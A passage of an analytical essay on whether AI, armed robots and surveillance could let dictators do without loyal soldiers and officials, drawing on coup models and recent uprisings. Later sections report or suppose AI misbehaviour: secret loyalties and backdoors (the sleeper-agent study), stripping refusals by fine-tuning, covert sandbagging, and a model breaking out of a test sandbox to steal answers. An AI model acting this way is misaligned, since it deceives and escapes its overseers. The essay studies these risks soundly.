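A government clearly benefits if the target is a small minority. Turkic Muslims make up about 1% of China's population, so Beijing could pay for Xinjiang's police with money from the rest of the country, and few officers elsewhere had relatives in the camps. Iran's police, by contrast, have wives, sisters and daughters who are subject to the dress code. But North Korea controls its majority very closely, which suggests that the number of human enforcers and the severity of the punishment matter more than the size of the target group. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as the two places with the most enforcers also have the harshest punishments.

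A better test would compare places with the same surveillance technology but different numbers of police. China may offer one, because *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found from government and company records that the same surveillance architecture operates in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. China's police do not seem to think the technology is enough. A report that Carrdus cites describes a Ministry of Public Security plan to give every village and city block in the country a Xinjiang-style police station by the end of 2025.

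## Can machines replace the soldiers and police who enforce a ruler's orders?

In late 2026 machines still could not do most of the work of an army or a police force. Ukraine's army regularly used them to kill people from a distance, but they could not reliably arrest a suspect, run a prison or hold a hostile city. However, a ruler can become safer without replacing every soldier. Refusals to obey orders tend to spread from one unit to the next, and a few units that cannot refuse may be enough to stop the spread.

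### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have always had to arm the people best able to overthrow them. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that wants to prevent democracy because voters would tax it to pay for public goods. The elite can accept democracy. It can build a strong army and pay the soldiers an "efficiency wage" high enough that a coup isn't worth the risk. Or it can build the army, pay less and risk a coup. In the model, the elite accepts democracy when inequality is low or repression would probably fail, and builds an army when inequality is high and repression works. Oil has an ambiguous effect because it gives the elite more money to pay soldiers but also gives the soldiers more to steal.

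On the usual view, a serious threat from rebels or a foreign enemy makes a coup more likely, because it forces the ruler to strengthen the army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this is wrong. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to defeat whatever the army was there to fight. In their model, a general of competence θ with military resources m defeats an opponent with resources x with probability

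θm / (θm + x)

The opponent can be the ruler's own guards, whose resources are set at 1, or the outside threat. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, the general's present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. A loyal general has to defeat only the threat, while a disloyal one has to defeat the guards and then the threat. The general therefore stays loyal if

b × chance of defeating the threat ≥ (chance of defeating the guards × chance of defeating the threat) − c

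Suppose θ = 1, m = 3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. The general has a 75% chance of defeating the guards. If the threat is weak, with resources of 1, the general has the same chance of defeating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.375 to the general and a coup about 0.46, so the general attempts a coup. If the threat has resources of 9, the general's chance of defeating it falls to 25%. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup about 0.09, so the general stays loyal.

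In this model, coups happen because generals know more than rulers about how serious a threat is. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives the army more than it needs, and the general, who knows the threat is smaller, is freer to turn the army against the ruler. Surveillance that gave the ruler an independent view of the threat could reduce the risk of a coup, even if it never caught a plotter.

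Generals can also betray a ruler by standing aside when he is threatened. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to defend the old one. According to Paine, a competent army will stay loyal only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite. Officers who plan to stand aside are hard to detect in advance because they don't have to plot with anyone.

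### Why a soldier obeys

The models above are about generals, but a simple inequality describes the choice facing a soldier or police officer whose commander has given an order to shoot. The soldier gets paid, or punished for refusing, only if the regime survives. If it falls, the next government may punish those who fired. The soldier obeys if

chance the regime survives × (pay + punishment for refusing) ≥ reluctance to shoot + chance it falls × punishment for having fired

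Reluctance includes conscience, sympathy for the protesters and the chance that a relative is among them. Suppose pay is worth 10, punishment for refusing is 30 and punishment for having fired is 20. A soldier whose reluctance is 18 obeys if the regime has at least a 63% chance of surviving.

Refusals spread because each one makes the regime less likely to survive. Suppose a regime has seven units and starts with a 90% chance of survival, which falls by ten percentage points whenever a unit refuses. The units decide in order, starting with the most reluctant.

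| Unit | Reluctance to shoot | Chance of survival needed for the unit to obey | Chance of survival when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 93% | 90% | Refuses |
| 2 | 30 | 83% | 80% | Refuses |
| 3 | 24 | 73% | 70% | Refuses |
| 4 | 18 | 63% | 60% | Refuses |
| 5 | 12 | 53% | 50% | Refuses |
| 6 | 6 | 43% | 40% | Refuses |
| 7 | 0 | 33% | 30% | Refuses |

The seventh unit is willing to shoot anyone and refuses only because the regime will probably fall. If the first unit had obeyed, the other six would have obeyed too.

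If the unit consists of machines, every term in the inequality drops out except the regime's chance of survival. A robot earns no pay, has no relatives in the crowd, and can't be deterred by punishment from this government or the next. It also doesn't fear the crowd, as the men in Leipzig in 1989 presumably did, though the inequality leaves that fear out. It follows its operators' commands and its software, so it can still fail to carry out an order because of a fault, a jammed signal or a rule against shooting civilians that its developers built in. All the terms still apply to the people who operate, repair and command the robots, but there may be far fewer of these people than there were soldiers.

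### How often defection decides the outcome

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* is the best-known attempt to measure how much defection matters. In the original 2008 article, they compiled 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought large changes, such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a defection only when security forces failed on a large scale to carry out orders, so a few deserters did not qualify.

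Nonviolent campaigns that caused such a defection were 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not. This number must refer to odds rather than probabilities, since many campaigns succeeded without any recorded defection. If a campaign would otherwise have a 30% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 raises that chance to 95%.

That effect is enormous and probably overestimated. Soldiers desert rulers who are about to lose, as the seventh unit does in the example, so some defections must result from the campaign's success rather than cause it. The data also end in 2006, and Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. According to a 2026 Journal of Democracy article on nonviolent action, regimes have adapted their repression and movements have to adapt in turn.

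The falls of four governments in 2024 and 2025 better illustrate how defection happens now. In Bangladesh, the UN human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests of July and August 2024, most of them shot by security forces. On 4 August the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, who is related by marriage to the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, agreed with other generals that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day.

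Syria's army collapsed during a rebel offensive that began on 27 November 2024. The rebels took Aleppo within days, while soldiers changed into civilian clothes and went home. On 4 December Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, and on 8 December the rebels reached Damascus and Assad fled to Moscow. By the inequality, the pay rise came too late to do much good, because nobody expected Assad to stay in power long enough to pay it. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which had rescued Assad in the previous decade, were too weak or too busy to rescue him again.

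In Nepal, police shot dead at least 19 protesters on 8 September 2025. Crowds set fire to parliament the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army flew ministers to safety but took control of the streets only after Oli had resigned. A month later in Madagascar, CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped put President Andry Rajoelina in power in 2009, announced that it would not shoot at protesters, and then claimed command of the armed forces. Rajoelina fled, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina became president.

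Madagascar is the only one of the four where a unit publicly mutinied in support of protesters. In Bangladesh and Nepal, the army declined to rescue the government and survived the change intact, as Paine's theory predicts. Syria fits the theory less well because the new rulers dissolved the army, though ordinary conscripts could still hope to go home unharmed.

These cases are weak evidence of how often soldiers refuse orders, because the government fell in all of them. Security forces obeyed in Belarus in 2020 and in Myanmar in 2021, and those regimes survived. Iran's regime also survived in January 2026, after far more killing.

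### Iran in January 2026

The protests began in late December 2025, after Iran's currency collapsed, and soon spread across the country. In the first ten days, according to the human rights group HRANA, security forces killed at least 34 protesters and arrested at least 2,076 people in 285 places. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called for demonstrations on 8 and 9 January, and millions took part across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since the 1979 revolution.

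Iran's dress-code cameras and other surveillance did not prevent any of this. They may have kept some people at home, though nobody can measure this, but there were still far more protesters than the police could arrest. The government cut almost all internet access. According to the *New York Times*, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered the security council on 9 January to crush the protests "by any means necessary". The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is the regime's own army and separate from the regular one, did most of the shooting along with its volunteer militia, the Basij. Foreign Shia militias helped them. By 19 January the government had regained control.

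The death toll is still disputed. The Iranian government, HRANA, a UN expert and the exile broadcaster Iran International have published figures. *Time* and the *Guardian* have also published figures from doctors, and Reuters has published one from an Iranian official.

| Who supplied the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official count, with 2,986 names |
| Iranian official, to Reuters | More than 5,000 | Internal government estimates |
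| HRANA | 7,007 | People identified by name, with another 11,744 cases under review |
| UN special rapporteur on Iran | Possibly more than 20,000 | Reports received by 22 January |
| Surgeon Amir Parasta, to *Time* | 30,304 | Civilian hospital records for 8 and 9 January |
| Network of medical workers, to the *Guardian* | Possibly more than 30,000 | Belief that officials registered under a tenth of deaths |
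| Iran International | 36,500 | Report it attributes to the Guards' intelligence service |

HRANA's number, which includes 207 members of the security forces, is the safest minimum, but the true total is probably higher. Iran International compiled its own list of 6,634 names and found fewer than 100 of them on the government's list. If both lists are genuine, at least 9,500 people died. The highest figures need more caution because Iran International did not publish the documents behind its estimate. Parasta also gave British media a figure of 25,654 for the period up to 23 January, which is lower than the figure for two days alone.

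The UN's fact-finding mission reported killings on a "shocking scale" in all 31 of Iran's provinces (Radio Farda, *کمیته حقیقت‌یاب سازمان ملل*). It concluded that the crackdown on protests amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026).

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that violence, not technology, saved the regime. That seems right about the two days that mattered most, but it leaves open why the men obeyed. A former interior ministry official told Iran International that preparations had begun in 2022. Planners chose sniper positions, and instructors prepared members of the forces psychologically to kill, including to finish off the wounded. If this account is accurate, the regime spent more than three years lowering its enforcers' reluctance to shoot. The Guards also stood to lose their businesses,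 and perhaps their lives, if the protesters won, and Paine's theory predicts loyalty in such a case.

Foreign militias are an old solution to the same problem, because foreigners have no relatives in the crowd. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) gives examples ranging from the Varangian Guard, the Scandinavian and other foreign soldiers who protected Byzantine emperors, to a foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars to set up in 2011. Armed robots would go further, because foreign troops still want wages and can go home.

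Protests started again after the massacres, in western Iran on 16 February and at universities on 21 February. Six months after the massacres, dozens of prisoners linked to the protests were under sentence of death, according to *بعد ستة أشهر* (Ilves, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had apologised to the nation in February, which suggests that the government still thought public opinion mattered even after shooting thousands of people.

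### What machines could do by late 2026

Ukraine has the most experience with armed robots. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes a fight near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. Most of Ukraine's several thousand ground robots look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. Both sides mainly used ground robots to carry supplies and wounded soldiers until better communications made it practical to arm them.

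People still operate these robots over a satellite link, usually Starlink, and the robots become useless when the link fails. Both sides' aerial drones increasingly fly themselves, but ground vehicles navigate broken terrain poorly. Ukraine's army considers humanoid robots heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

In some ways, a dictator would find such machines easier to use at home. City streets are smoother than a battlefield, and protesters rarely have jammers. But the dictator might not control the satellites that connect the machines. Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals in February 2026, and a foreign company could disable a dictator's robots in the same way during an uprising.

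Police robots are less advanced. Forces in Los Angeles, Houston, Honolulu and several other US cities have used four-legged robots, according to the legal publication Lawfare, which describes semi-autonomous police robots as being at an early stage. New York tried a patrol robot in a subway station, where officers accompanied it, and withdrew it after a few months. Drones are more useful against crowds. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, and the farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

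An arrest is much harder for a robot than a factory job. If an arrest takes ten steps and the robot completes each one 96% of the time, which might be good enough on a production line, it will complete all ten only about two times in three. The robot could retry some steps, but this would be harder than in a factory because the suspect would be trying to get away.

Killing is easier to automate than arrest because it involves fewer steps. An armed drone has to find a person and fire, whereas an arresting officer has to find the right person, catch and restrain them without killing them, and take them somewhere. Other people then have to guard, feed and question the prisoner, perhaps for years. A regime that kills its suspects cannot question them, and it loses their labour unless it has other machines to replace them.

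Holding a city takes even more people. Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population requires 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Tehran, with about nine million people, that means 180,000. The ratio comes from past occupations and is very rough, and one operator with several drones may watch more streets than one soldier. But Ukraine's fleet of ground robots is only a few per cent of 180,000, and the robots cannot search a flat or run a checkpoint.

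### The last mile

In a later article, *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that however closely an autocrat can now watch people, "seeing is not enforcing". In delivery, the last mile is the final stretch of the route and often the hardest to automate. Here it means stopping a person after a surveillance system has flagged them. People still do most of this work, and they can shirk, disobey or change sides.

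The recent cases mostly support Lian. The governments of Bangladesh, Syria, Nepal and Madagascar all fell, but not because they couldn't find the protesters or rebels. Iran's government could also find its opponents, and it survived because armed men were willing to shoot them.

Other writers expect machines to close the gap. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* includes automated violence, alongside surveillance, among the ways AI could help regimes suppress dissent. A regime could gain a great deal from automating only part of its force. In the example with seven units, replacing just the most reluctant one with machines prevents the whole mutiny. The regime's chance of survival stays at 90%, and the second unit needs only 83% to obey, so it obeys, and so do the other five.

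This protection is limited. If a larger crowd or a split in the elite cuts the regime's initial chance of survival to 80%, the second unit refuses and the remaining five then refuse too. Automating the second unit as well would prevent this, because the third unit needs only a 73% chance of survival to obey. Each additional unit replaced by machines therefore lets the regime withstand a bigger shock, provided the machines work and can do what the soldiers would have done.

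That proviso matters least when the task is shooting into a crowd. A few hundred armed drones with loyal operators might be enough to disperse a crowd, or to persuade wavering officers that the regime will survive. A ruler who wanted to guard against another Bucharest, where the troops went back to barracks, would therefore not need robots that can run prisons. Human police could make the arrests afterward, which is safer and less distasteful work once the streets are empty. Iran's January massacre suggests that two days of shooting can be enough to end an uprising. If states ever agree on a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, it may not cover their use by police.

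No government is known to have put down a mass uprising with armed robots, so nobody knows how the people running such a force would behave. Drone operators are further from their victims than riflemen, which may make them less reluctant to shoot, although some US drone crews have described lasting distress at what they saw on their screens. A small group of operators and software engineers is easier to pay well and watch closely than a whole army. But the regime also depends more on each of them, since it could lose the use of ten armed robots if the one operator who controls them refuses an order.

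## Can a ruler use AI to watch or replace officials and allies?

AI can help a ruler catch corrupt and disloyal officials, and it can do a growing share of officials' routine work. No government is known to have used it to replace the ministers, governors and party bosses who could bring a ruler down. A ruler who did so would have to trust the engineers and companies behind the AI, and perhaps the AI itself.

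### Why rulers put up with bad officials

Able officials make a government work better, but they are also better at overthrowing it, so rulers often prefer loyal people who are not very good at their jobs. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. Arendt thought totalitarian states favoured "crackpots and fools" because mediocre people were more likely to stay loyal.

According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) contains the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, able viziers (the chief ministers of Muslim rulers) are dangerous because they can tell which plotters are likely to win.

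Suppose plotters ask a vizier to join them, and one plot in five would succeed. He would gain as much from joining a successful plot as he would lose from joining a failed one. A vizier who knows nothing about the plotters turns them all down, since most plots fail. One who judges plots correctly 90% of the time joins those that look strong, and about 69% of these succeed. With these odds, the ruler is safe only if the vizier is right no more than 80% of the time. If half of all plots would succeed, any vizier who does better than a coin toss is a threat, so a vizier who can give good advice is most dangerous to the rulers who most need it.

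The threat of punishment matters only if the ruler survives, as with soldiers ordered to shoot. It therefore cannot deter a vizier who always knows which plots will fail and never joins those.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes the problem worse. It lowers the risk of losing power but makes the consequences of losing it more severe, so the ruler cares even more about loyalty. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance to prevent a disaster such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls the original model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

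### Catching them in time

*The AI Autocrat*, by Gunitsky and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), describes two ways AI might free rulers from this trade-off. Rulers could use it to watch their subordinates more closely, or to do without them.

Surveillance can work where punishment fails because it can expose a plot while the ruler still has the power to stop it. The table continues the example in which one plot in five would succeed, on the assumption that every plot caught by surveillance fails.

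| How often the vizier judges plots correctly | Penalty needed to deter the vizier without surveillance | Share of plots surveillance must catch if the penalty only equals the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Equal to the reward | None |
| 90% | 2.25 times the reward | 28% |
| 99% | 25 times the reward | 48% |
| 100% | No penalty is enough | 50% |

A ruler who could catch half of all plots in time could therefore appoint the most capable vizier available. But this works only against officials who do something surveillance can detect. An official who simply plans to stand aside in a crisis, like the officers in Paine's theory, doesn't need to contact anybody. And if the system often accuses loyal officials, they have less reason to stay loyal.

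China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials, though mainly for corruption. A system called Zero Trust cross-referenced more than 150 government databases for signs of misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) reported that it had helped catch 8,721 officials in just 30 counties and cities, an average of about 290 each. Most kept their jobs after a warning or light punishment. A researcher quoted in Futurism's *Did it work too well?* said the system was usually right but bad at explaining its conclusions, so it needed a human working closely with it.

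Local governments began scaling back Zero Trust in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. The people who could switch it off were close colleagues of those it might incriminate, and sometimes it might incriminate them too. Rulers may also have reasons to tolerate corruption, which pays officials for their loyalty and gives the ruler something to use against them later, as Burma's junta understood. A ruler who tolerates corruption for these reasons would want the system's files but not hundreds of prosecutions in every county.

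Beijing has since returned to the idea with more support from top leaders. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for new anti-corruption tools, and guidelines on using AI to monitor public bidding followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That month investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, after AI flagged several tenders. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees reviewing their bids. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) records that the system's alerts led to several verified cases.

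Quiet disobedience leaves much less evidence than rigged bids, which produce records of prices and payments that software can compare. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is nonetheless making such disobedience easier to detect. Civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or think. Governments now collect more data on their staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems, so leaders can find and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal.

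For example, an official who delays deportation orders can usually blame a backlog. Software might show that the same person settles every other kind of case in a week. But if the whole office delays deportations, no colleague is faster, so the delay looks normal. Nagawa's argument is therefore more convincing for lone objectors than for a ministry whose officials all delay. The software also relies on records that officials keep, and in Xinjiang officials learned to report that everything was fine.

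### What governments have replaced so far

Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". Gunitsky's clearest Russian example of an actual replacement comes from television. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, said in 2024 that some of its presenters did not exist, and noted that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as the Channel One editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Presenters are easy to replace because they read out what somebody else has approved. Russia has had less success with jobs that need judgement, such as writing the summaries that Pauk was supposed to produce for the FSB.

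In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The government will assess ministers on how well and how quickly they make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

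The following month the government launched its first four agents. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* lists them as procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run their own agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the companies that have joined FedAI.

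So far the UAE seems to be retraining its officials rather than removing them. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports on a programme to train more than 80,000 government employees. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's taskforce, said in June that AI was meant to enhance people's abilities, not replace them (Dubai Eye, *UAE steps up Agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation*). A government that needs its staff to cooperate would say this whatever it intended, but it would be unlikely to train 80,000 people it planned to dismiss.

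Even if the UAE meets its target, the half of government procedures it covers may include very few important decisions. Democracies are automating the same kind of work. Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that in April 2026 the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than it listed in the Biden administration's final year.

The UAE's rulers also still rely on their relatives. The ministers of defence, finance and foreign affairs all belong to the ruling families of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and the president's brother, Sheikh Mansour, oversees the AI project. None of the first four AI agents does the kind of senior job these relatives hold.

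Allies are harder to replace than clerks because their power comes from more than their posts. A regional governor may have a business empire, a loyal police chief and thousands of people who owe the governor their jobs. A ruler can give the governor's paperwork to a machine, but the governor keeps those connections and now has a grievance. To replace such people safely, a ruler must first break up their networks, which rulers have so far done with purges and the help of other allies.

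### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier think that a ruler who automates the state will replace a large group of unreliable people with a smaller one that is harder to understand. AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge whether these specialists do that work honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors but also deposed several of them. In AD 193 the Guard murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

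The engineers who run a surveillance system affect which threats it flags and what the ruler sees. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on the security services for information. A future ruler may get such warnings through software. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. The ruler might not be able to tell this from an ordinary fault, whereas a general who refuses an order usually has to do so openly.

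This is a strong objection, and the vizier example makes it stronger. A vizier is most dangerous when he knows which plots will succeed. The engineers are in a similar position because they see the evidence of a plot before the ruler does, and the surveillance system is least likely to catch them.

Russia already tries to keep its technical workers. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their employers from taxes. It excused them again when it mobilised reservists that September. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot quickly train new ones, so it has to hold on to all of them. In selectorate theory, keeping them all is expensive but sensible, because each engineer has less bargaining power if many others could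 do the job. But Russia's policy is only indirect evidence of praetorian power, because its banks and factories needed these people too, and there is no sign that any of them threatened Putin.

A ruler could also have two teams of engineers watch for plots separately. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of being disloyal when a coup begins. If either team can alert the ruler directly, the chance of missing the coup falls from 10% to 1%. But there is now a 19% chance that at least one team is disloyal, and a disloyal team can invent a plot as easily as hide one. The calculation assumes that the teams do not collude or depend on the same supplier.

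Many governments would depend on the same few suppliers because they cannot build advanced AI at home. For instance, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre that OpenAI and the UAE are building in Abu Dhabi, so American companies subject to American law will run much of the computing infrastructure the UAE's plans rely on. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, although the Communist Party has far more power over them than Abu Dhabi has over OpenAI.

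A foreign supplier can cut off a government without meaning to. Anthropic released a model called Fable on 9 June 2026. Schneier recounts that three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. The restrictions lasted until 30 June. Any ministry that relied on Fable would have had to switch to another model or stop work for over two weeks.

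A ruler can reduce this risk by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody abroad can then switch it off. The ruler still needs chips, and sanctions force Russia and North Korea to import these through semi-legal schemes at a premium, according to The Insider. But a seller that stops deliveries usually cannot stop chips that are already running, so foreigners have less power during a coup over a ruler who depends on imported chips than over one who depends on an online service.

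### Why bureaucracy may always need people

Some critics doubt that a government could run without officials, even if nobody betrayed it. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They think large language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which systematically reorganise relationships between people, and that it is a mistake to see the models as independent agents in the making. A model connects its user with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, even though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

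If Farrell and Shalizi are right, a ruler who replaces a ministry with a model still depends on other people. The model's categories and tendencies come from those who wrote the text, chose the training data and decided which answers were good. Somebody also has to settle conflicts between the government's aims, such as when the tax office wants to close a factory that the army needs. A ruler who reviews 100 of the million decisions the system makes each day sees one in 10,000, so people or machines must use their own judgement for the rest.

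This argument supports the claim that human influence would remain more strongly than the claim that anyone would have leverage. People who wrote training texts cannot withdraw them during a crisis, and a ruler does not fear people who don't know they are influencing the government. Farrell and Shalizi also think that models only "loosely approximate human reasoning", which is already an understatement for the models of late 2026. Even if everything else they say about bureaucracy is true, a ruler could still be much safer with 50 officials than with 50,000.

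### Could AI systems maintain one another?

The reply to the praetorian objection is that a ruler may need the engineers only temporarily. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that AI systems will soon be fully autonomous. One system could then write the code, a second could inspect it, and a third could check that the ruler's reports match the raw data. Forethought expects AI that surpasses human experts to speed up AI research. It also estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such AI, so there might be enough of them to do the inspecting.

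A ruler could do without the engineers only if these systems could repair unforeseen failures, including during an attack. The ruler would also need robots to replace chips and keep the power and cooling running, or would still depend on technicians. None of this seems impossible, and the software will probably be ready before the robots.

Making the inspections trustworthy is harder. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, so the ruler would want inspectors from developers that use different data and methods, which would give those developers some influence. The ruler could test the inspectors by having faults planted for them to find. But the ruler would then have to rely on whoever plants the faults, and a real fault that someone has carefully hidden may look nothing like the planted ones.

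The first AI inspector is the most important because the engineers it is meant to replace have to build it. A ruler who cannot judge their work cannot judge the inspector either. Someone must also have the authority to shut the system down or change its instructions. If several people share that authority, the ruler needs their cooperation, but if the ruler alone holds a password or key, anyone who steals it takes over the state.

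### Would the machines be loyal?

An AI official, like a robot soldier, has no pay or relatives that could affect its loyalty, but it may still serve someone other than the ruler. Forethought describes secret loyalties, in which a system appears to follow the law or its official users while working for someone who influenced its training. The head of an AI company could tell obedient systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to its successors, until a secretly loyal system was running part of an army.

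Researchers have already built simple models of this kind. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Responding to a trigger the researchers chose is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

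Forethought worries mainly about company leaders and officials who might use secret loyalties in AI systems to seize power. The same method would threaten a dictator already in power. A foreign developer, an intelligence service or the dictator's own engineers could plant a secret loyalty, and Forethought thinks it could be very difficult to detect, especially if the people checking know less about AI than the people who built it. Having AI systems inspect one another would not protect the dictator if one compromised system had trained the inspectors.

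A developer may also train a model to refuse illegitimate orders, such as orders to help with a coup. These refusals would matter to a ruler who rents a model from abroad, since the developer controls its training and can ban users, as OpenAI has done. They matter much less to a state that has a copy of the weights, because researchers have repeatedly removed most refusals from such models with a small amount of further training.

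A model with ethical doubts about an order might secretly do poor work instead of refusing. Asked to find dissidents, for instance, it might overlook some and blame poor data. For a ruler, such an official would be worse than one who refuses openly, since open refusal is at least easy to notice.

It is uncertain how likely this would be in a model that a state trained itself. The state could reward the model for finding dissidents, but the model would probably also learn from a lot of text by people who disapprove of secret police.

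The state could try to train a model not to object, but a model that no longer refuses openly might still refuse covertly. The state could more easily hide the purpose of the work, since a model that only sorts posts into 38 topics may have no reason to refuse. Hiding the purpose would be much harder with an AI minister, which would need to understand the ruler's aims to be useful.

A model can also do damage while trying to follow its instructions. Schneier describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, with its safety filters off. The model broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. An AI governor ordered to reduce complaints might delete them, as some human governors have done, because that is the easiest way to lower the number.

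Failures like these are hardest to detect where nobody can check the answers. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but a ruler who asks a model which generals are disloyal has no list of correct answers and may discover the model's mistake only during a coup.

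## Could a regime take most of a country's output without its people's consent?

A regime can seize a great deal without consent. Stalin's government took almost half of Ukraine's grain harvest in 1932 while the people who had grown it starved. It is harder to keep doing this, because people usually produce little if they can't keep much of it. Automation might remove this limit if surveillance stopped people from slacking and hiding output, or if machines did the work instead.

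### Bandits and taxpayers

People can respond to a greedy ruler by working less, hiding what they produce, leaving or rebelling. The economist Mancur Olson explained how this affects rulers by comparing them to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. A "stationary bandit", who settles in one place and keeps rivals out, does better by taking only part, so that people have a reason to plant again. *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (Gregory and Harrison, 2004) describes Olson's ruler as one who would tax heavily and reinvest the surplus. His subjects have no say in the tax rate, but his need for next year's harvest gives them some protection.

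In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that rulers take as much revenue as they can, but that how much they can take depends on their bargaining power, which comes from who controls the resources they need, as well as on the cost of measuring and collecting taxes and how far ahead they plan. Collection is much cheaper when most people pay without resisting, which they tend to do if they trust the ruler to keep promises and expect their neighbours to pay too. English kings, for example, gave Parliament more say in return for taxes that they would have struggled to collect by force. Surveillance makes collection cheaper and automation reduces the number of people whose work the ruler needs, so both could weaken the public's bargaining power.

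### The most profitable rate

A simple model gives an idea of how much difference this could make. Suppose the ruler takes a share t of everything the country produces and people keep the rest, 1 − t. How far output falls as t rises depends partly on responsiveness, or how strongly people's effort reacts. If responsiveness is 1, people who keep 10% less work 10% less. If it is 0.3, they work about 3% less. It also depends on the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, which measures how much their effort matters to output. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% fall in effort cuts output by about 0.6%. Multiplying responsiveness by the labour share gives b, and

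revenue is proportional to t × (1 − t)^b

A higher rate gives the ruler a larger share of a smaller total. Revenue peaks where the gain from taking slightly more equals the loss from lower output, which happens when 1 − t = b × t. The best rate for the ruler is therefore

t = 1 / (1 + b)

The table sets output at 100 when the ruler takes nothing.

| Situation | Labour share | Responsiveness | Best rate | Output | Ruler takes | Others keep |
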